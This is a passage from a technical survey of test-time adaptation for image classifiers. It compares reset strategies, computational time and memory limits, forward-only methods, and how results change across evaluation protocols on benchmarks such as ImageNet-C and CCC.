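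### The reset rule as part of the setting

These results are hard to compare unless the setting defines when a model may return to its source weights. Two experiments can use the same images and loss, yet one may rely on a signal that the other doesn't have.

| Reset | Example | Information needed | Learning discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each input | MEMO | None about the stream | Everything, after every prediction |
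| At announced boundaries | Tent as usually tested | A signal that conditions have changed | Everything from the condition that ended, even if it will return |
| At fixed intervals | RDumb | A suitable interval, chosen in advance | Everything since the last reset, whether sound or not |
| On a warning sign | SAR, ASR | A measurable sign of trouble and a threshold | Everything since the last reset, or only part of it |
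| Never | PeTTA, EATA | No signal, though usually some safeguard | Nothing on purpose, though new updates may overwrite old ones |

Some methods fall between the last two rows. CoTTA restores a few randomly chosen weights to their source values at every step, and ROID keeps mixing in the source weights, so both continually discard a little of what the model learned during adaptation.

Resetting at a fixed interval requires no signal during deployment, but somebody has to choose the interval, and the best choice depends on the method. RDumb did best with 1,000 steps. In one experiment, *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* replaced the trigger of its own method, ASR, with a fixed interval and kept most of the rest of the method. Of the four intervals tested, 20,000 steps worked best, while 1,000 steps gave an accuracy of only 1.1 per cent on CCC-Hard. A user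 needs labelled data from similar conditions to run such a comparison.

Full resets also interrupt good adaptation. The same paper compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each of RDumb's resets on CCC-Hard. About 40 per cent of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and the model then took 214 batches to recover. The other resets raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* also objects to scheduled resets, because a dependable system shouldn't suddenly get worse.

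Resetting only after a warning sign avoids needless resets, but it works only if the sign appears in time. SAR resets when entropy becomes extremely low. In the ASR experiments, adding this rule to ROID reduced accuracy on one CCC-Hard run from 11.8 to 5.3 per cent.

### ASR: resetting part of the network

ASR (adaptive and selective reset, 2026) determines when to reset and how much of the network to restore. It can be added to methods such as ETA and ROID.

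Its warning sign is a narrowing of the predicted classes. For each batch, ASR averages the network's raw scores over all images, turns the average into probabilities p̂, and computes the concentration

Cₜ = Σ p̂(c) log p̂(c), summed over the classes c.

This is entropy with its sign reversed, so a higher value means that fewer classes dominate. With four classes, an even spread gives −1.39, while (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives −0.94. Averaging the raw scores gives confident predictions more influence, which is useful because they cause most of the updates. When ASR averaged the probabilities instead, its accuracy on CCC-Hard was 0.7 per cent.

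ASR compares Cₜ with a running average of earlier values, C̄ₜ₋₁, and resets the weights as soon as Cₜ is higher. A stream that always contains few classes also raises the average, so the rule responds to increases in concentration rather than to imbalance itself. After each reset, the average restarts from a high value to give the model time to adapt.

Even a healthy model will therefore reset eventually, because the average falls until an ordinary fluctuation exceeds it. This makes ASR partly a self-adjusting timer. Resetting a healthy model seems to do no harm, since in a test on the chained corruptions, a lower threshold caused more false alarms and still improved accuracy.

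The share of layers that ASR resets, counted back from the output, is

rₜ = r₀ + λ (Cₜ − C̄ₜ₋₁),

with r₀ = 0.5 and λ = 20 for a ResNet-50. If the concentration exceeds its average by 0.01, the last 70 per cent of the layers return to their source weights. From 0.025 upwards, all of them do.

The reset starts at the output because research on training with wrong labels found that the damage starts in the last layers. A model that trains on its own mistakes is in much the same position, so its early layers are more likely to contain adaptation worth keeping. On one CCC-Hard run, resetting the last 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the layers gave accuracies of 16.8, 20.8, 19.7 and 16.0 per cent, so partial resets did better than a full one. But every partial reset started from the output, so the comparison doesn't test whether the last layers are the right ones to reset.

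ASR is also designed to recover some of what it erases. It averages the adapted weights between resets, merges these averages over time, and uses a penalty like EATA's to pull important weights towards the result. Each average counts all steps equally because the last weights before a reset are the most likely to be corrupted.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on CCC with ROID and a ResNet-50. ReservoirTTA stores several adapted models.

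| | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID alone | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 |
| With fixed resets | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 |
| With ReservoirTTA | 50.86 | 40.89 | 13.71 |
| With ASR | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 |

Fixed resets helped only on CCC-Hard, where ROID was at real risk of collapse. ASR helped at every difficulty level, and by far the most on CCC-Hard, though accuracy there was still below 25 per cent. Most of the gain comes from the reset itself. On one CCC-Hard run, ASR's reset without its other parts reached 19.4 per cent accuracy, against 14.1 per cent for fixed resets.

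The test conditions somewhat favour ASR, because its settings were tuned on 5 per cent of a CCC-Hard stream with the same speed and order as one of the nine test runs. Resets also cannot help a method that fails between them. On a very small vision transformer, ROID scored 0.1 per cent on CCC-Hard, and neither fixed resets nor ASR changed the score.

### Changes at irregular times

Every stage of a CCC run has the same length, which might favor resetting the weights at a fixed interval, so the ASR experiments included a version with random stage lengths. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CCC-Hard for one order of corruptions.

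| | Regular changes | Irregular changes |
|---|---|---|
| ROID alone | 9.63 | 16.51 |
| ROID with fixed resets | 14.03 | 15.99 |
| ROID with ASR | 21.22 | 21.56 |
| ETA alone | 0.41 | 1.83 |
| ETA with fixed resets | 9.46 | 11.88 |
| ETA with ASR | 15.95 | 17.61 |

With ROID, fixed resets lost their advantage on the irregular stream and ended half a point behind no resets. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* concludes that a fixed schedule can hinder adaptation when changes are hard and unpredictable. A weaker conclusion also fits the results. Fixed resets did better on the irregular stream than on the regular one, and they fell behind only because ROID without resets improved by almost seven points. Irregular timing doesn't obviously explain that improvement. With ETA, which collapses on its own, fixed resets remained far better than none. They are probably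 worth using when the underlying method is likely to collapse, whatever the timing of the changes.

### Keeping what was learned

A full reset discards what a model has learned about fog, even if fog returns every morning. *ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps several models, each specialised in one kind of condition. It groups incoming images by style features, starts a new model when it finds a new group, and sends each image to the model that suits it.

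Vray and colleagues argue that a single model suffers both from forgetting and from interference between updates made under different conditions. With separate models, a mistake made in fog affects only the model for fog. They also report that the variance of ETA's weights grows in proportion to time, whereas EATA's penalty, or mixing weights from several models, keeps it bounded.

That model can still go wrong by itself. In the experiments from the ASR paper, which proposes a competing method, ReservoirTTA combined with EATA reached 51.5 per cent on CCC-Easy, ahead of fixed resets (50.0) and ASR (50.4). On CCC-Hard it scored 7.6, behind fixed resets (11.1) and ASR (16.2). Dividing the stream among several models doesn't improve the pseudo-labels, and on CCC-Hard most of them are wrong.

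The same paper tested recurring conditions directly, by repeating four severe corruptions of ImageNet-C 20 times. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | First visit | Twentieth visit |
|---|---|---|
| ROID alone | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| With fixed resets | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| With ReservoirTTA | 31.5 | 37.1 |
| With ASR | 35.7 | 43.0 |

With fixed resets, the model's final score was almost the same as its first. ReservoirTTA started lower, gained five points by the second visit, then stayed near 37 per cent and never caught up with ROID alone. ASR also resets, but it gained seven points. Without its recovery penalty, it still reached 41.2 per cent on the last visit. Retaining knowledge therefore does not require a separate model for each condition.

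However, every visit used the same 5,000 images per corruption, and Hoang and colleagues also repeated their test images, so some of the improvement may come from training on the same images many times. The IMSE experiment used new images when each corruption returned, so it is better evidence that stored knowledge of a condition remains useful.

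## Limits on time and memory during adaptation (from 2023)

In the experiments described so far, the next batch arrived only after the method had finished with the previous one, so a method that took a minute per batch could score as well as one that took a millisecond. On a real stream, such as video from a camera, inputs keep arriving while the method runs, so a slow method either misses some of them or returns its predictions late.

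Papers on timing use "offline" for the usual protocol, in which the stream waits for the method. Earlier, the term meant adaptation to a whole target set, but in the timing papers it covers even Tent's one-pass online results. Sreeram and colleagues, who developed the Tempora framework, point out this clash and suggest "fully offline" for access to the whole target set. Below, a result is *untimed* if the stream waits for the method and *timed* if it does not.

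### A stream that keeps moving

Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, tested methods on a stream with a constant speed. If a batch arrives every γ milliseconds and a method needs δ milliseconds to process one, the method adapts only to every C-th batch, where

C = ⌈δ/γ⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The batches in between still get predictions, from the most recently adapted model.

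Suppose batches arrive every 100 ms and adaptation takes 250 ms, so C = 3. The method starts adapting to the first batch at 0 ms and finishes at 250 ms. It does not adapt to the batches that arrive at 100 and 200 ms, and it then idles until the fourth batch arrives at 300 ms.

By default, the stream runs as fast as the unadapted model can process it. At that speed, C was 1 for batch statistics, 3 for Tent, 54 for MEMO, which uses many altered copies of each input, and 810 for DDA, which uses a diffusion model to redraw each input in the style of the source data. The table shows the percentage error on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The model is a ResNet-50, reset for each corruption type.

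| | Untimed | Timed |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Batch statistics mixed with source statistics | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| SHOT, online | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| CoTTA | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| MEMO | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| DDA | 64.4 | 82.0 |

SHOT, from 2020, overtook both Tent and SAR, and CoTTA fell behind the simple mixture of statistics. According to the paper's text, this mixture also beat SAR, but in its table SAR is 3.3 points ahead. MEMO and DDA were so slow that the unadapted model in effect made nearly all the predictions. EATA stayed in first place and also came first on streams up to 16 times slower. SAR was second of five methods on the slowest streams and fourth on the fastest.

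SHOT was the only method that improved under a time limit, probably because its extra updates were doing harm. On ImageNet-R, its error was 70.3 per cent without the limit, worse than the unadapted model's 63.8 per cent, and fell to 62.6 per cent with it.

Skipping batches also helped SHOT and Tent when Alfarra and colleagues chained the corruption types without resets. Both methods deteriorated along the chain in the untimed version, as Tent had in earlier tests. In the timed version they made fewer updates and became competitive with EATA and SAR. But RoTTA did much worse when timed in the setting it was designed for. Its error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 26.5 to 49.0 per cent, above the unadapted model's 43.5. Alfarra and colleagues explain that when RoTTA is slow, it stores fewer inputs in its memory, which makes the memory less diverse.

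The penalty from a time limit depends partly on tuning. On four corruption types, quadrupling Tent's learning rate lowered its timed error from 60.8 to 55.9 per cent, slightly below the 56.4 per cent it had at the original rate without a time limit. Larger steps can apparently make up for taking fewer of them, but the time limit still raised Tent's error by about four points at every learning rate tested. The limit does not always change how methods rank. On a vision transformer, SAR lost 10.7 points and Tent lost 6.1, but SAR remained well ahead.

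### Hard deadlines

Sreeram and colleagues object that this protocol assumes a second copy of the model can run in parallel, taking no extra time or memory, to label the batches that the method misses. A small device may not have enough memory for a second copy. The protocol also rounds a method's processing time up to a whole number of batch intervals, so if batches arrive every 100 ms, methods that take 101 ms and 200 ms both adapt to half the stream.

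Tempora's first case has a single model and a buffer that holds only the latest batch. When the model becomes free, it takes that batch, and any older unprocessed batch gets no prediction. In the example with 250 ms of adaptation, the model finishes its first batch at 250 ms and starts on the third, which arrived at 200 ms. It finishes that one at 500 ms, just as the sixth arrives. Continuing this way, it processes two of every five batches, compared with one in three under the earlier protocol.

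The buffer helps most when a method is only slightly too slow for the stream. Recomputing batch statistics took 41.1 ms per batch, while a new batch arrived every 39.9 ms. The buffer raised the share of batches the model served from 50.1 to 97.2 per cent.

A missed batch counts as zero correct answers. If aᵢ is the accuracy on batch i, N is the number of batches, α is the share of them that the model serves and ā is its average accuracy on those, then its overall score, or *utility*, is

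U = (1/N) Σ aᵢ (over served batches) = α ā

The unadapted model serves every batch, so its utility is just its accuracy, a₀. To break even, an adaptive method needs α ā = a₀, or

ā = a₀/α

If a method serves half the batches, α is 0.5 and ā must be 2a₀, twice the accuracy of the unadapted model. This is impossible when the unadapted model is right more than half the time. On the brightness corruption of ImageNet-C, for example, the unadapted model scores 59.1 per cent, so the method would need 118.2 per cent.

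### Delay and total budget

In the second case, the model serves every batch, but a prediction loses value with delay. A user submits the next batch as soon as the previous predictions appear, and each prediction has the value

κ = 1 / (1 + d/(T − λ)),

where λ is the unadapted model's response time, d is the delay beyond it, and T is the response time at which the value has halved. With λ = 39.9 ms and T = 100 ms, Tent takes 97.1 ms per batch, so d = 57.2 and κ = 0.51. Its accuracy of 42.9 per cent is then worth 22.0.

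Tent's predictions for a batch are ready after 41.1 ms, but the next batch has to wait for the gradient step to finish. A user who paused for a tenth of a second between batches would hardly notice this delay, so the most demanding case is when batches arrive without a pause.

The third case limits the total extra time that adaptation may take. Once the method reaches this limit, the model labels the remaining batches without further updates. This case applies, for example, to a drone with a limited battery.

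The table gives utility in per cent on ImageNet-C, averaged over its 15 corruption types, with a ResNet-50 on a desktop graphics card (an RTX 4080). SHOT-IM is SHOT without pseudo-labels, ETA is EATA without its penalty, and CMF is Lee and Chang's method with the Kalman filter.

| | Time per batch (ms) | Untimed | New batch every 39.9 ms | Value halves at 100 ms | Budget of 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
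| No adaptation | 38.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Batch statistics | 41.1 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 22.0 | 0.8 |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 0.9 |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 | 42.4 | 13.5 | 18.1 | 32.2 |
| CMF | 160.1 | 49.1 | 11.5 | 16.4 | 0.5 |
| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 0.4 |

The second copy of the model makes a large difference to accuracy. In the protocol of Alfarra and colleagues, where the second copy still made predictions for missed batches, Tent had an accuracy of 38.4 per cent. Here, on a stream of about the same relative speed, Tent scored 16.6 per cent, less than the model without adaptation.

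The very low scores in the last column have a less fundamental cause: Tent and most of the other gradient methods discard the source normalisation statistics at the start. Tent used up its budget after 18 of the 781 batches, which did not give it usable replacements, and the frozen model was then right only 0.1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. SHOT-IM keeps the source statistics. When Sreeram and colleagues let ETA keep them too, its score on brightness rose from 1.6 to 66.5. A method that may have to stop early should therefore keep them.

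Sreeram and colleagues varied the strictness of each case, for 16 time limits in all, and tested each limit on the 15 corruption types. Without a time limit, CMF had the highest accuracy on ten types. With time limits, it fell short of the highest accuracy in 211 of 240 evaluations, by 15 points on average, and in 79 it did worse than no adaptation. ETA did not have the highest accuracy on any type in the untimed test, but it did in 103 of the timed evaluations.

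CMF lost on five corruption types even without a time limit, so it would have lost 80 of the 240 evaluations if time had made no difference. The figure of 211 also depends on how many strict limits the study included. The rank correlation between untimed and timed scores is more useful for choosing a method. With hard deadlines and a new batch every 39.9 ms, it averaged −0.19, so the untimed ranking did not help predict the timed one. With a new batch every 159.6 ms, it was 0.97.

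### Why gradients need memory

A network that only makes predictions can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. To compute the gradient for its scales, however, Tent multiplies the normalised features x̂ from the forward pass by ∂L/∂z, which is available only after the backward pass has gone through all the later layers. Tent therefore has to keep intermediate results from nearly every layer, for every image in the batch, until the backward pass reaches them. Training less than 1 per cent of the weights saves little of this memory, because Tent's scales and shifts are spread throughout the network.

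Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a vision transformer (ViT-Base) in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*. The table gives memory in megabytes.

| Images per batch | 1 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 346 | 458 | 819 |
| Tent | 426 | 1,550 | 5,165 |
| CoTTA | 1,792 | 5,226 | 16,836 |

Each additional image in a batch uses about 7.5 megabytes of memory without adaptation and 75 with Tent. With one image per batch, Tent uses only 80 megabytes more than inference without adaptation. Using small batches is therefore the simplest way to save memory, but it makes entropy minimisation less reliable.

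### Adapting with forward passes only

The method proposed by Niu and colleagues, FOA, needs 832 megabytes with batches of 64, just 13 more than plain inference. It leaves the weights alone and searches for three prompts, the same kind of added input that KFF trains. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Draw 28 candidate prompts from a normal distribution.
2. Run the batch through the network once with each candidate.
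3. Score each candidate by the entropy of the predictions plus the distance between the batch's feature statistics and those of source images, in every layer.
4. Output the predictions of the best candidate, and move the distribution towards the candidates that scored well.

FOA moves the distribution with CMA-ES, an established search algorithm that needs no gradient because it uses only the ranking of the candidates. FOA also shifts the network's final features by the difference between their average on source images and their recent average on the stream.

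This approach also works where a backward pass is impossible. Many devices run *quantised* models, which store numbers with 8 bits instead of 32 to save time and memory. The rounding has no useful gradient, and some specialised chips have the weights built in. On an 8-bit transformer, FOA reached 63.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-C. Niu and colleagues estimated its memory use at 208 megabytes by dividing the 32-bit figure by four.

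The next table covers the 32-bit model on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with the time for 50,000 images on one graphics card.

| | Accuracy (%) | Time (s) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5 | 119 | 819 |
| Shift of the final features only | 59.1 | 120 | 821 |
| Tent | 59.6 | 259 | 5,165 |
| SAR | 62.7 | 517 | 5,166 |
| FOA, 2 candidates | 59.6 | 255 | 830 |
| FOA, 6 candidates | 62.7 | 740 | 830 |
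| FOA, 28 candidates | 66.3 | 3,386 | 832 |

FOA saves memory but, with 28 candidates, takes 13 times as long as Tent. All of this time delays the prediction, because FOA has to compare the candidates before predicting. Much of its lead over Tent comes from one corruption type, fog, on which Tent's accuracy collapsed to 2.3 per cent. Without fog, the lead shrinks from 6.7 points to 2.0.

Most of the benefit comes from the new loss rather than the search. When Niu and colleagues minimised the same loss with gradients on the normalisation layers, accuracy was 70.5 per cent, against 65.4 for FOA without the feature shift. Gradients on the prompts gave only 64.6, so FOA is less accurate because it can change only the prompts, not because of its search algorithm. CMA-ES cannot handle the much larger number of parameters in the normalisation layers, and accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent when they tried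 it.

FOA is source-light because it needs feature statistics from source images, but 32 unlabelled images are enough. It suits transformers better than convolutional networks, where a prompt has less influence on the whole image. On Gaussian noise with a ResNet-50, FOA scored 22.6 per cent and Tent scored 29.4 per cent.

A later method, *FOZO* (2026), needs only two forward passes per batch. It moves the prompt a small distance in a random direction, then the same distance in the opposite direction, and estimates the slope from the difference in loss. Skipping the search may use the fewest resources. Shifting the final features without a search came within half a point of Tent's accuracy and took one second longer than no adaptation.

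### Measurements on small devices

In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) ran adaptation methods on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 4B and a Jetson Orin. On the Raspberry Pi, SHOT's peak memory was 1.08 times that of the unadapted model. The ratio was 1.05 for T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier and uses no gradients. SAR used the most processor capacity.

SHOT uses only 8 per cent more memory, far less than Tent's sixfold increase on the vision transformer, although Danilowski and colleagues call SHOT's memory use high. SHOT's increase is probably smaller because the BoTTA tests use small images and networks, so the stored intermediate results take up less of the total memory. The extra memory needed for gradients therefore has to be measured for each model and device.

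The same researchers argue that small devices should not adapt during every prediction. A phone could collect images, adapt when it has resources to spare, and then use the adapted model unchanged until the next adaptation. Predictions would not have to wait for adaptation, but the phone may collect few images. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, the unadapted model scored 26.9 per cent. No method worked well with 64 images or fewer. SHOT reached 37.1 per cent after adapting to 128 images and about 74 per cent after 8,192, while Tent and SAR gave no improvement with 512 or fewer.

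These scores come from all 10,000 images of the corruption. When Danilowski and colleagues scored SHOT only on the 128 images it had adapted to, it reached 45.3 per cent, so the usual practice of testing on the images used for adaptation overstates how much a small sample helps with later inputs. The collected images also need to come from similar conditions. When they included several corruption types, SHOT did worse than the unadapted model because its clusters mixed images from different conditions.

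### Whether faster hardware will remove the limits

For a fixed task, faster hardware can remove these limits, and in some cases it already has. A camera with 30 frames a second takes 2.1 seconds to fill a batch of 64. The desktop card in the Tempora tests needs 0.04 seconds to label that batch without adaptation and 0.10 seconds with Tent, so it would be idle most of the time either way. Waiting for the batch to fill would delay the predictions far more than adaptation does.

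Better hardware can also reduce the time adaptation takes relative to prediction. Sreeram and colleagues ran a ResNet-18 on a Raspberry Pi 5 and on the desktop card. Tent's extra work took 2.7 times as long as a plain prediction on the Raspberry Pi, but only about as long as a plain prediction on the card. When batches arrived as fast as each device could label them without adaptation, Tent processed 30 per cent of them on the Raspberry Pi and 52 per cent on the card. Even on the card, its utility was 41.3 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent for no adaptation.

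The objection is weaker when the workload grows with the hardware. The desktop card can label the images of about 53 such cameras if it does nothing else, but only 13 if each batch takes four times the work. A faster card would raise both numbers, but adaptation would still take up capacity that could serve more cameras or run a larger and perhaps more robust model. In their survey, Niu and colleagues describe using the extra computation for repeated sampling or search instead, without changing the model's state.

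Faster chips are also not always better at adaptation. Some speed up prediction through quantisation, which lowers numerical precision, and built-in weights, which cannot be updated. Gradient methods need both precision and updatable weights, so Tent could not run on such a chip, however much time was available.

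## Why results from one setting fail in another

Tent improved a network's performance on shuffled ImageNet-C images but made it worse when Gong and colleagues sorted the same images by class. Most papers test methods in only one or two settings, so such reversals are easy to miss. Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute the conflicting conclusions of earlier studies to ambiguous settings, outdated networks and inconsistent tuning. Since 2022, several groups have tested the same methods in more than one setting.

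### Four protocols

In *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, first presented in 2022, Su, Xu and Jia sorted experiments into four protocols, based on whether a method may change how the source model was trained and whether it gets one pass over the target data or several.

Su, Xu and Jia's own method, TTAC, stores the mean and covariance of each class's features on the source images. During deployment it estimates the same statistics from pseudo-labelled target images and trains the network to match them to the stored ones, class by class. TTT++, an older method, aligns the features of all classes together and can add an auxiliary task to the source training. The table gives the percentage error on CIFAR-10-C, which was 29.15 without adaptation.

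| | One pass, training unchanged | One pass, training changed | Several passes, training unchanged | Several passes, training changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 14.27 | – | 12.60 | – |
| SHOT | 13.95 | – | 14.70 | – |
| TTT++ | 13.69 | 13.00 | – | 9.80 |
| TTAC | 10.94 | 10.69 | 9.42 | 8.52 |

TTAC beats TTT++ wherever both ran under the same protocol. But comparing one-pass TTAC (10.94) with TTT++ in its usual form (9.80) would lead to the opposite conclusion. The ranking of SHOT and Tent also reverses between protocols, including on CIFAR-100-C.

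The four protocols still don't specify whether a method may store and reuse recent images, which can change how methods rank. In the one-pass tests, every method could keep a queue of 4,096 recent images and train on it more than once. On the snow images of ImageNet-C, the queue lowered SHOT's error from 51.5 to 46.9 per cent and Tent's from 48.4 to 47.8, which moved SHOT ahead of Tent. A queue that long brings an online method closer to adapting to a whole target set. Liang and colleagues likewise note that adapting to one batch becomes a form of domain adaptation once the batch is large enough.

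TTAC also had stored source statistics, which SHOT and Tent did not. When Su and colleagues replaced these statistics with estimates based on the classifier's weights, TTAC's error rose from 10.94 to 13.74 per cent and its lead over SHOT shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. Nearly all of that lead therefore came from the stored statistics.

### Two kinds of shift

Until 2023, researchers mostly tested online methods on corrupted photographs, and methods that adapt to a whole target set on shifts such as photographs to clip art. A difference in results could therefore come from the setting or from the images. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues ran 13 methods on both kinds of data. They also tested a version of the online methods that made ten passes over the data.

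The table gives some of their results as percentage accuracy. T3A adjusts only the final classifier. NRC and AdaContrast adapt to a whole target set. NRC makes the model's predictions for neighbouring images agree, while AdaContrast uses contrastive learning, which compares altered copies of images.

| | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5 | 18.2 | 59.8 |
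| Batch statistics | 79.0 | 31.7 | 59.3 |
| T3A, one pass | 61.2 | 18.1 | 63.8 |
| EATA, one pass | 81.5 | 48.3 | 60.7 |
| EATA, ten passes | 82.9 | 51.0 | 61.2 |
| NRC | 82.1 | 32.1 | 69.6 |
| AdaContrast | 84.2 | 27.5 | 67.6 |

EATA was the best one-pass method on ImageNet-C but gained less than a point on Office-Home, where NRC gained almost ten. The number of passes explains little of this gap, because ten passes brought EATA only half a point closer to NRC. EATA more likely fell behind because it relies on new normalisation statistics, which do not correct the kind of shift found in Office-Home.

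NRC and AdaContrast have the reverse problem, doing poorly on ImageNet-C despite having access to the complete target set. This may be because the source model initially misclassifies more than four in five images, so an image's neighbours are a poor guide to its class.

### Tuning without labels

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared nine algorithms on a range of shifts under two evaluation protocols. Even with the best possible hyperparameters for each algorithm, none could handle all the common types of shift. Results also varied greatly with the quality of the source model. Hyperparameters such as the learning rate were another problem. They are hard to choose online because every update changes the model that processes the next batch, so a learning rate that looks good on early batches may ruin performance on later ones.

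*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared seven rules for choosing a method's settings with an ideal choice based on the true labels. On CIFAR-100-C, where the unadapted model's accuracy was 53.6 per cent, Tent scored 60.2 per cent and MEMO 61.3 with the ideal choice. When the settings were chosen by the entropy of the predictions, Tent scored 5.3 and MEMO 61.0. Across the seven rules, Tent's accuracy ranged from 5.3 to 59.9 per cent, and MEMO's only from 59.3 to 61.1. MEMO resets after every image, so damage from a bad learning rate cannot accumulate.

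Tuning can also make a method look stable in one paper and unstable in another. Three papers tested Tent on CIFAR-100-C with shuffled images, one corruption type after another and no resets. Its error was 60.9 per cent in the original CoTTA experiments, 33.7 in those of Yu and colleagues, and 81.1 in the 2024 benchmark UniTTA. The error without adaptation was about 46 per cent in all three, and batch statistics alone gave 35 or 36, so the difference must come from the gradient steps. Yu and colleagues had tuned their methods by grid search on Gaussian noise, the first corruption type, which probably kept Tent's steps small enough. Tent's well-known collapse in continual adaptation therefore depends partly on the learning rate.

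*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) also found that final performance depends crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes, for every model and method it studied. It proposes tuning on the held-out corruption types of ImageNet-C and using the same values on other datasets. This prevents tuning on the test data, but it doesn't help if the later stream is much longer than the one used for tuning, or ordered differently.

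### Thirty-six kinds of stream

*UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the order of the conditions and the order of the classes as separate properties of a stream. Conditions can be shuffled, correlated, or arranged in unbroken blocks, and they can be either equally or unequally common, which makes six options. Classes have the same six options, so there are 36 combinations.

To generate the classes, Du and colleagues give each class i a probability αᵢ that the next image belongs to it as well. If the stream leaves the class, it moves to any of the others with equal probability. With n classes, αᵢ = 1/n is the same as shuffling, and αᵢ = 1 produces an unbroken block. A run of one class lasts 1/(1 − αᵢ) images on average, and the long-run class proportions πᵢ satisfy

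(1 − α₁)π₁ = (1 − α₂)π₂ = … = (1 − αₙ)πₙ

The same probabilities therefore control both correlation and imbalance. In the standard correlated and imbalanced stream, the most common class has α = 0.95, so its runs last 20 images on average, and it occurs ten times as often as the rarest class. By the equation, the rarest class must then have α = 0.5, so its runs last two images on average. A second set of probabilities controls the correlation and imbalance of the conditions.

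Du and colleagues tested 24 kinds of stream, leaving out those with unbroken blocks of one class, which they considered unrealistic. The table gives the error rate (%) on ImageNet-C for four of these streams, all with balanced classes and conditions, and the mean over the 12 streams in their main results. The last row is their own method, which keeps separate normalisation statistics for each condition and class.

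| | Shuffled classes, conditions in blocks | Shuffled classes, conditions shuffled | Correlated classes, conditions in blocks | Correlated classes, conditions shuffled | Mean of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.9 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| Tent | 70.6 | 91.9 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 95.9 |
| CoTTA | 66.9 | 80.7 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 91.2 |
| ROID | 60.7 | 79.2 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 93.8 |
| RoTTA | 67.8 | 79.9 | 71.7 | 80.5 | 76.9 |
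| LAME | 82.6 | 82.3 | 74.5 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| UniTTA | 78.1 | 78.0 | 70.3 | 66.8 | 69.7 |

Du and colleagues conclude that each method typically does best in the setting it was designed for and transfers poorly to others. The poor transfer is clear, but other methods can still outperform a method in the setting it was designed for. ROID beats CoTTA by six points in the first column, which is the setting CoTTA was designed for.

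The mean also favours methods that exploit correlation, because ten of the 12 streams in it have correlated classes. UniTTA has the best mean by more than five points, yet in the first column its error is 17 points higher than ROID's. The mean is therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for shuffled inputs.

### What methods depend on

These failures all happen when a method relies on a condition that the new setting doesn't provide. The original setting may have made some quantity possible to estimate, such as the mean of a feature under fog, or kept mistakes from doing lasting harm. Without the condition it relies on, the method will fail even if the images and the network stay the same.

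Batch statistics are the clearest example because they need large batches from one condition with many classes. *Learning to Adapt to Online Streams with Distribution Shifts* (2023) found that Tent does worse with batches of ten than with larger ones on most rapidly changing streams, and suggests that each condition has to last much longer than a batch. Test-time training, which learns from one image at a time, held up better when conditions changed quickly.

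The UniTTA results show how much the error rises when each part of the assumption fails. On CIFAR-10-C, using batch statistics gave an error of 21.0 per cent when the conditions came in blocks and the classes were shuffled. Shuffling the conditions as well raised the error to 34.2 per cent. Keeping the conditions in blocks but correlating the classes raised it to 49.4 per cent, worse than the unadapted model's 43.8 per cent.

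Adaptation can work without large batches. GOLD, the method presented in *The Golden Subspace* (2026), stays stable with batches of 4 to 64 images, though the paper recommends at least 16 to 32. The evidence on LAME conflicts. Boudiaf and colleagues found an average gain of nearly four points over a wide range of batch sizes, while Du and colleagues found LAME very sensitive to batch size. The first result is an average over seven test streams, which could hide large changes on any one of them.

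Equal class proportions matter to SHOT because of its diversity term. Suppose that 80 per cent of a hospital's patients have a disease and a model labels every scan correctly with full confidence. SHOT's confidence term is then 0 and its diversity term is −0.50. If the model changed 30 per cent of all its labels from "diseased" to "healthy" and stayed fully confident, its predictions would be evenly split and the diversity term would fall to −0.69. The loss would be lower, although 30 per cent of the diagnoses would be wrong. SHOT's pseudo-labels may resist such a change, but they come from the same model.

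LAME relies on the opposite property, that images close together in the stream share a class. Part of Du and colleagues' method uses this property more simply, by averaging each image's features with those of the previous image before classifying it. This helps when both images show a dog but mixes in irrelevant features when the previous one shows a lorry, so the method uses the current image alone unless averaging makes the prediction more confident.

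Resets erase mistakes, but they do not improve any estimate. Yu and colleagues tested the same methods with a reset after each corruption type and with no resets. On ImageNet-C, removing the resets lowered Tent's accuracy from 43.8 to 37.1 per cent and CoTTA's from 38.9 to 33.6, but EATA's only from 48.3 to 47.8. On CIFAR-10-C, all three did slightly better without resets, CoTTA by almost three points. A reset also erases what the model has usefully learned, so it helps only if the mistakes outweigh that learning, and on CIFAR-10-C they evidently did not.

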